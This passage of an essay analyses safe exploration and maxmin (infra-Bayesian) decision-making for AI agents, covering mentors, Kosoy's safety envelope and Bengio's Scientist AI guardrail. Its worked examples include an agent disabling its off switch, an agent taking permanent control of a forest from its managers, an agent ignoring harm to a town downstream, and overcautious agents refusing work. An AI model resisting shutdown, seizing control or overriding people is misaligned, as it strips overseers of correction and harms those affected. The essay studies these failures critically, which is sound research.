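The second step limits the harm from each error. Before acting on a prediction, the agent checks whether the mentor has recommended that action in a situation within a distance of 0.0001 of the current one. If not, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts, and local generalization caps the harm from a wrong prediction at about 0.0001, so a hundred such errors add at most about 0.01.

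The last step changes only the analysis, not the algorithm. Avoiding one particular disaster doesn't generally lead to high rewards. But the agent never sees its safety scores, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, and its guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose a definition that tracks where each action is likely to lead. They show that, at any time, the agent's probability of being in any given set of bad situations is at most about 0.01 higher than the mentor's. Over 100 million rounds, this difference can lose the agent about a million units of reward, or 0.01 a round.

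As the number of rounds grows, both this average loss and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help go to zero. The agent and mentor are compared on separate runs from the same starting point, so an agent in hell is judged against a mentor who reached heaven. This standard is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's, which does not penalize past errors. It is weaker than Kosoy's in one respect, because the agent is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance, not the best possible performance.

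The result is much weaker in higher dimensions. If situations differ in *n* dimensions, the average loss shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of rounds. With ten dimensions, reducing it to 0.01 takes around 10^44 rounds. Plaut and colleagues think an initial set of recorded examples could help a lot, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions. They also point out that the agent must see the whole state of its world, know the class of possible mentor policies, and measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which remains a major open problem.

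### Growing outwards from safe actions

Kosoy's expanding safety envelope gives the agent, for every hypothesis, a list of the actions that are safe if that hypothesis is true, so the agent needs no mentor while it is running. Each list includes a best long-run action for every state. The agent starts by exploring only the actions that appear on all the lists. It uses what it observes to rule out hypotheses, adds any action that appears on all the remaining lists, and then explores the larger set.

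An example world has four states. Each round, the agent receives a reward of 0.5 in the yard, 0 in the workshop, 1 in the plant and 0 in ruin, which has no exit. The yard has a red door and a blue door. One leads to the plant and the other to ruin, but the agent doesn't know which. The workshop has a lever that sends the agent back to the yard if the red door leads to the plant, and does nothing if the blue door does.

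| Stage | Actions the agent knows to be safe | What it finds out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay in the yard, enter the workshop, pull the lever, walk out | The lever sends it back to the yard |
| 2 | The same, plus the red door | The red door leads to the plant |
| 3 | The same, plus staying in the plant | It earns 1 a round from then on |

If the agent chooses at random among its safe actions, it pulls the lever after six rounds on average, without ever needing to try the blue door. With γ at 0.999, it loses less than 0.01 from the delay.

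An agent that could plan its whole life in advance would also find this route, whether it was Bayesian or maxmin. But such planning is NP-hard in worlds with traps, and the method's advantage is that an agent can check efficiently, one expansion at a time, whether its safe actions will lead it to a good policy.

Now suppose that the lever does nothing in either world. The agent's set of safe actions never grows, so it stays in the yard and earns 0.5 a round. Its guarantee still holds, because *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares the agent only with the best policy that uses discoverable safe actions. As with regret relative to a law, the agent is held to a lower standard when it knows less.

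A richer prior causes a different problem. Suppose the agent assigns 49% probability to each of the two original worlds and 2% to a third, in which the lever sends it back to the yard but both doors lead to ruin. Once the lever has sent the agent back to the yard, the red door is good with a probability of about 96%. Opening it is worth 0.96 and staying in the yard 0.5, but an agent that insists on certainty never opens it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as a significant limitation that an agent with a rich prior can discover safe actions only approximately.

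The agent could set the third world aside and act on the other two, to which it initially gave a combined probability of 98%. In general, it would look for the most probable group of hypotheses that permits safe study. Kosoy speculated that this search is related to the unique games conjecture, which holds that, for certain systems of simple constraints, it is NP-hard to tell those where nearly all the constraints can be satisfied from those where almost none can. If all the constraints can be satisfied, finding a solution is easy. Kosoy thought the envelope might be similar, with an easy check when every hypothesis permits safe study, and otherwise a search that an efficient algorithm could only approximate.

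On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. But Kosoy never proved that the conjecture makes the search for a safe group of hypotheses hard, so the proof doesn't settle how hard that search is or supply the approximate method Kosoy hoped for. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests using the conjecture in a similar way to find the best achievable approximation for Bayesian planning with traps, but this hasn't been proved either.

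Kosoy draws a general principle from this approach: an agent should be optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty it can resolve only by risking a great loss. The agent should assume that the lever may be informative, because finding out takes a round or two, and that an unknown door may lead to ruin. The principle would also free the agent stuck on machine A, but it would leave the agent with two levers and a blank screen as pessimistic as before, because no experiment can resolve that agent's uncertainty. Kosoy suggests that the principle may be a good approximation to optimal behaviour, but does not present it as a theorem. It also requires the agent to know in advance which experiments risk little, which is difficult because the worst traps look safe to test.

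Experiments with computation are usually safe, since running a program seldom does lasting harm. Metacognitive agents, Kosoy's newer name for the agents in Turing reinforcement learning, are still a research direction. They would use such experiments to approximate plans that are too hard to compute exactly, and to notice when their current beliefs allow safe study. This could help an agent see that the lever is worth pulling, but without a working lever, no amount of computing would show which door is good.

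### Where nobody knows

The heaven-and-hell proof remains valid, but these methods avoid its conclusion by giving the agent knowledge that the proof assumes it lacks, such as an advisor's habits, a mentor's answers or a list of safe actions. This is reasonable when the knowledge exists, as it does for a surgeon or an engineer with long records. An infra-Bayesian agent with such a helper would have less to be pessimistic about.

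But none of the theorems covers an infra-Bayesian agent. Kosoy's theorem about an advisor and Cohen and Hutter's results about a mentor both assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, and Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy is in a known class. Kosoy has said there might be a way to merge infra-Bayesianism with Cohen and Hutter's approach. A merged theory would presumably need a helper whose actions are safe whatever Murphy does, which is harder to find than one whose actions are safe in a single fixed world.

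An agent that relies on a helper who is guessing takes on the helper's risk. Suppose the town with the algae asks an expert whether to release the microbe, and the expert has never seen one like it. If the expert would release it, with a 10% chance of killing the fish, an agent that performs as well as the expert has zero regret but runs the same 10% risk. Plaut and colleagues say it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

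*Learning When Not to Learn* replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. If situations keep arriving at random from one fixed distribution, the agent can start with familiar ones and move on to less familiar ones, with average regret that goes to zero. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the paper proves that there is no safe way to explore and no such guarantee. Abstaining also requires that doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for a town whose algae are slowly poisoning it.

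Plaut and colleagues suggest another source of knowledge for an agent without a mentor, though their model does not include it. The agent could learn from mild harm, provided that the danger causes mild harm before it causes permanent harm. Similarly, someone who survives a bad case of food poisoning is more careful with food afterwards.

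## Is the remaining caution a cost or a safeguard?

When an agent has no mentor, no safe starting point and no mild harm to learn from, some of its pessimism will last for life. Critics of maxmin count this as lost performance. But if the agent is powerful and its mistakes could be permanent, its designers might be glad that it holds back.

### The case for a safeguard

Someone who welcomes the caution could argue as follows.

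1. The worst harms are mostly irreversible.
2. Where harm is irreversible, wrongly acting is worse than wrongly holding back.
3. A maxmin agent holds back whenever it can't rule out such a harm.
4. Its residual pessimism therefore protects people.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. If an AI escaped human control, for example, people might never regain it. For this reason, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's group, invokes the precautionary principle in calling for safer alternatives to AI agents.

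The second premise depends on whether anyone corrects the agent. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe 0.85 a round and an untried action that yields either 1 a round or permanent ruin. If an agent with γ = 0.999 wrongly holds back for 100 rounds, until people find out that the action is harmless and tell it, it loses about 0.014. Wrongly acting would have lost it 0.85, about sixty times as much. With such a review coming, holding back is better on average whenever the chance of ruin is above about 1.7%. Without any review, the threshold is 15%, as before. The premise also fails where delay itself does permanent harm.

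The third premise is the weakest. It is true of the machine that may break only because, in that example, the agent's utility function includes the harm, holding back has the better worst case, and the designers left the danger to Murphy instead of giving it a probability.

### Whose worst case?

A maxmin agent judges the worst case by its own utility, which may leave out the people it affects. Suppose an agent runs a factory and its reward is the factory's output. One process yields exactly 0.8 but may poison the river. Another yields between 0.6 and 0.9 and can't affect the river. The agent picks the first because 0.8 is higher than the second's worst case of 0.6. It ignores the danger to the town downstream, which doesn't affect its reward.

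Caution of this kind can even lead an agent to stop its supervisors from switching it off. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 a round while it runs and nothing if people switch it off at the start, which they might do with any probability from 0 to 0.5. It could disable the switch, which would reduce its earnings to a certain 0.55 a round. A Bayesian who considers every probability in the range equally likely values leaving the switch alone at 0.6, so it leaves it alone. The maxmin agent, which assumes the worst case, values leaving it alone at 0.4, so it disables the switch. The Bayesian would also disable the switch if doing so left it with more than 0.6 a round.

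Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent left the keyboard alone because one of its models defined reward as a person's satisfaction. This suggests making the agent uncertain about what people want and having it learn. Dearnaley asked in *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning* whether that would work. If human values are an unknown part of the environment, Murphy chooses them, within whatever limits the evidence sets. Dearnaley wondered whether the agent would then study human values to narrow Murphy's choices, or consider the study pointless because it would always expect to find the worst.

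The replies don't settle this, but two small examples show that it depends on what the agent could do with the answer. Suppose people want either a park or a library on an empty site, and the one they want is worth 1 to them and the other 0. An agent that doesn't ask can guarantee 0.5 by tossing a coin. An agent that asks can guarantee close to 1 if its law ties people's answers to what they want, because it can then learn what to build from whichever answer Murphy chooses.

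Now suppose people value a park at 0.5 and a library at somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9. In the worst case they say 0.2, and the agent builds the park, as it would have done without asking. Asking then only wastes time, so Dearnaley's worry is justified here. A second law can fix this, as it did for the agent betting on yellow balls. If asking loses 0.01 and under the second law people value the library at 0.8 or more, the agent will ask if it gives that law a prior weight above about 3%.

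A respondent in the same thread raised a different problem, while advising readers to take the answer with a big grain of salt. The utility function that makes a worst-case agent behave well may look strange to people, which makes it harder for them to check what the agent has learned about their values. Suppose people value the safe machine at 0.85 but still prefer the risky one, because they think its chance of breaking is about 5%. A worst-case agent that allows for any chance up to 20% values the risky machine at 0.8. It will choose the risky machine, as people want, only if it records the safe machine as worth less than 0.8, and anyone who inspects that number will think the agent has misunderstood them.

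Dearnaley replied that the agent should match people's preferences between gambles as well as between outcomes. Those preferences determine the utility function up to its scale and zero point, so it ought to make sense to us. That goal is reasonable, but a maxmin agent that considers a wider range of probabilities than people do can't always meet it. In the example, the agent can have the right utilities or make the right choice, but not both, unless its designers also give it people's view of the odds.

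Another comment in the thread compares Murphy to entropy, the tendency of things to fall into disorder. Disorder usually makes matters worse, but in a bad enough world some random disruption would help. Someone who scores 10% on a quiz with five options per question would do better by guessing at random, and a minefield left over from a war is worse than bare ground. A maxmin agent assumes that anything it can't predict will make things worse, so its view of chance is most misleading where things are already terrible.

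### When the drastic step has the better guarantee

Nothing in the maxmin rule ensures that holding back has the better worst case, although the safeguard argument relies on this. Suppose an agent advises a forest's managers. If it leaves them in charge, the forest is worth between 0.2 and 1 per round, depending on what they do, with a best estimate of 0.6. The agent could instead take over permanently and follow a rigid plan worth exactly 0.4 per round.

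| | Guaranteed value | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people in charge | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Take over for good | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A maxmin agent compares the worst-case values, 0.2 for leaving people in charge and 0.4 for taking over, and takes over. An agent that maximises expected value or follows minimax regret would leave people in charge. In this case, pessimism leads to the kind of irreversible and probably mistaken act it was supposed to prevent.

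The example is plausible for an infra-Bayesian agent. Its laws leave open whatever is too complicated to model, and Aryal and colleagues name humans, other AI agents and institutions among the things that make an environment too complicated. It is therefore natural to leave people's behaviour to Murphy, and an agent that assumes the worst of people has a reason to reduce their influence.

Learning can prevent the takeover if bad management does no lasting damage. Suppose the agent also has a law under which the forest is worth at least 0.5 in every round with people in charge. It can leave them in charge and step in the first time the value drops below 0.5. Under the original law this policy loses at most 0.2 in one round, so with γ at 0.999 the agent will wait if the second law has a weight above about 0.2%. But if a single bad decision could burn the forest and leave its value at 0.2 permanently,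 stepping in afterwards doesn't help. The agent then leaves people in charge only if the second law has a weight above two thirds.

The readers who argued about a meteor were debating a version of this problem. A fire that destroys the forest whatever anyone does drops out of the comparison, as their meteor did. But suppose the rigid plan would save the forest from the fire, so that the plan is worth 0.4 either way. If leaving people in charge is worth 0.6 without a fire and 0 with one, the agent takes over only when it gives the fire a weight above one third. If its designers put the fire inside a single law that allows any probability from 0 to 1, the agent takes over however unlikely the fire is.

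One of those readers wanted the agent to ignore the meteor and care only about its winnings, partly to avoid working out its utility in every possible world. The difficulty, as the reader saw it, is that ignoring something that can only do harm is optimistic, while ignoring something that can only help, such as a wider world full of better games, is pessimistic. In the forest, ignoring the fire would prevent the takeover, but the agent would also fail to consider whether its own actions made a fire more likely.

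In *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay against the maxmin rule, Nate Soares argues that "inaction is a choice" and that an agent has to bet on one of its options whatever it does. He also shows that a maxmin agent can be reckless. In his Game of Drawers, a player opens drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes it faces.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (worth $3 on average) | Win $2 |
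| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (worth $5 on average) | Win $10 |

The worst-case expected payoff is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so a maxmin player opens A and almost certainly loses $1,000. Maxmin protects only against uncertainty about which box it is. The player still weighs the known 99% chance of a loss as a Bayesian would. A maxmin agent would therefore accept a known 1% chance of ending everything for a large enough prize.

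Soares would rather put the caution into the utilities. If ruin counts as −10 instead of 0, a Bayesian who gives it a 2% chance values the untried action at 0.78 and stays with the safe one, worth 0.85. This protects against ruin whether or not its odds are known, and people can see how much weight the agent gives to disaster. But the agent still needs a probability of ruin, and where nobody has tried anything similar, the 2% may have no better basis than the limits of a credal set.

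### What the caution gives up

The experiment with the −1000 reward by Aryal and colleagues gives the clearest measurements of how much reward the agent loses by being cautious. Their agent stores a finite list of ways to evaluate its prospects, applies maxmin to the list at each step, and updates the list with what it observes. As a check, they gave it a list with a single entry, so that it had nothing to be pessimistic about, and its choices exactly matched a Bayesian agent's in four ordinary bandit problems.

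They then compared it with Bayesian agents that expected different shares of worlds to be risky. The table shows total regret over a run.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
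| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong odds, but no better than one with the correct odds, even when nearly every world was risky. Aryal and colleagues also tried a Bayesian agent that uses posterior sampling, but with the wrong odds its median regret was still 595.2.

If these medians are typical of risky and safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent saves about 600 in a risky world and loses about 39 in a safe one, compared with a Bayesian who expects 1% of worlds to be risky. Its caution is therefore worthwhile on average if more than about 6% of worlds are risky. Designers have a fair reason to prefer it if they can't say whether the share is 1% or 20%, but not if they know it is 1%.

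The experiment can't show whether the same holds for permanent harm, because its problems are stateless and so contain no traps. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work.

Maxmin can also paralyse an agent. Soares imagines that a tennis match is over and a friend has supplied a logical formula that is true exactly if Anabel won. A person who hasn't worked out the formula might say the probability that she won is either 0 or 1, without knowing which. Soares argues that under maxmin this person would refuse to bet on either player, even at a billion to one. The example is less damaging if the agent can toss a coin to decide whom to back, because it then has an even chance of winning the bet whoever won the match. But if the bookmaker takes bets only on Anabel, the coin doesn't help, and the agent still refuses to bet at a billion to one.

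Forgone gains matter for safety too, because people choose which systems to use. According to Fortune (2026), Bengio said that companies were pouring money into AI agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", and called the pressure to automate work "irresistible". He told 80,000 Hours that racing is rational for each company individually, since one that held back a dangerous model would drop out of the competition and lose its influence.

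Suppose a bold system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, a moderately cautious one 0.5%, and a very cautious one 0.1%. If the very cautious system turns down so much work that only a fifth of firms adopt it and the rest use the bold one, the average risk per firm is about 1.6%. If nine tenths of firms adopt the moderately cautious system and the rest use the bold one, the average is about 0.65%. Making each system more cautious can therefore increase the overall risk, unless a law or an agreement stops firms from switching to bolder systems.

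### Caution as a separate check

Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, puts the caution elsewhere, in the design of the system itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a system that answers questions with probabilities and has no goals that could lead it to act. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, released a formal safety case for it in July 2026. That paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a predictor that learns to separate "somebody wrote that X" from "X is true", so people can ask it about the world rather than about what a person would say. Its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it, so it should have no stake in the outcome.

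The predictor can then serve as a guardrail for other systems. Before a system gives an answer or takes an action, the guardrail estimates the odds of a specific harm if the system proceeds and if it abstains. It blocks the output if the logarithm of their ratio exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the threshold corresponds to a ratio of 3. If the chance of harm is 1% with the action and 0.1% without it, the ratio is about 10, and the guardrail blocks the action. If the chance is 1% with the action and 5% without it, the guardrail allows the action. This addresses two weaknesses of the safeguard argument, because the guardrail counts harm to people instead of losses to the agent and doesn't assume that doing nothing is safe. But the ratio doesn't measure how much risk an action adds. If an action raises the chance of harm from 5% to 10%, the ratio is only about 2.1, so the guardrail allows it, although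 it adds far more risk than the action that raised the chance from 0.1% to 1%. A designer might want to limit the added risk as well.

This caution is Bayesian rather than maxmin. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that when the predictor is uncertain about what counts as harm, its probabilities move away from 0 and 1, so the guardrail will probably reject the request. It could also refuse a question when its confidence in the answer is low. He thinks society should decide how much risk to accept. A risk threshold is easier to debate in public than the limits of a credal set, which have a similar effect but are much harder for an outsider to find.

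The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how well they fit the training objective, and prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies that by at most 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and the training has no reason to favour them. The theorem does not establish either number.

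It also leaves out the cases that matter most for residual pessimism. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data, and they consider only harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause. If a town asks about a microbe unlike any other, one honest underestimate of the risk could be enough to kill the fish. Bengio and colleagues prove that confident errors become rare across the questions people typically ask, but they acknowledge that the predictor may still be overconfident about unusual ones. A question about an irreversible step that nobody has taken before is likely to be unusual.

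Other criticisms are practical. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory and think it may arrive too late. The main objection used to be that the world wants agents, but Bengio now says the same predictor can be made into an agent without losing its guarantees. He also responded in the interview to the worry that a system that only predicts can't experiment, saying that the predictor can estimate how informative an experiment would be while the guardrail excludes harmful ones. That works only for experiments whose dangers the predictor can foresee, and Kosoy's safe exploration has the same limit.

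Wiblin also put an expected-value objection to Bengio. If rough fixes to current systems could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, then going from 10% to zero is worth only a quarter as much. Bengio replied that people can pursue both, and that even a 1% chance of something going terribly wrong is unacceptable to him. He takes the danger as a reason to try another line of research quickly, not as a rule for choosing actions. As a rule, a 1% limit would give no answer when every option, including doing nothing, exceeds it.

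### When each verdict holds

The same rule can protect people in one situation and harm them in another, as several of the earlier examples show.

| Situation | What a maxmin agent does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The town lives well with its algae, and the microbe might kill the fish | Leaves the lake alone, giving up at most 0.1 | Safeguard |
| The algae are slowly poisoning the town | Leaves the lake alone, at 0.2 | Cost, unless the microbe is very likely to kill the fish |
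| Records show that a machine breaks 1% of the time, but the agent's law allows 20% | Never uses the machine | Cost, which designers can remove by tightening the law |
| People manage the forest unpredictably | Takes over for good | Danger |

Caution is a safeguard in cases like the lake with harmless algae, where the harm would be permanent, waiting is tolerable, the gain from acting is small, and the agent's utility includes the fish. It also helps if people review what the agent refuses to do, because they can then supply evidence or change its law. An agent with a mentor already has this help. A fixed record can partly replace a mentor if the people who made it chose well.

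The caution is mainly a cost when evidence about the danger exists but hasn't reached the agent, or when the gain is large and the present situation is bad. It is also mainly a cost when choices repeat and mistakes can be repaired, because an agent with suitable laws could safely have tried the option and learned.

The forest is the most worrying case, because an observer who expects a maxmin agent to be timid won't anticipate the takeover. Designers can check for this in advance by working out, for each law they give the agent, which available option has the best worst case and whether they would be content to see the agent choose it. If that option is a drastic step, adding more ambiguity about the alternatives will only strengthen the agent's preference for it.
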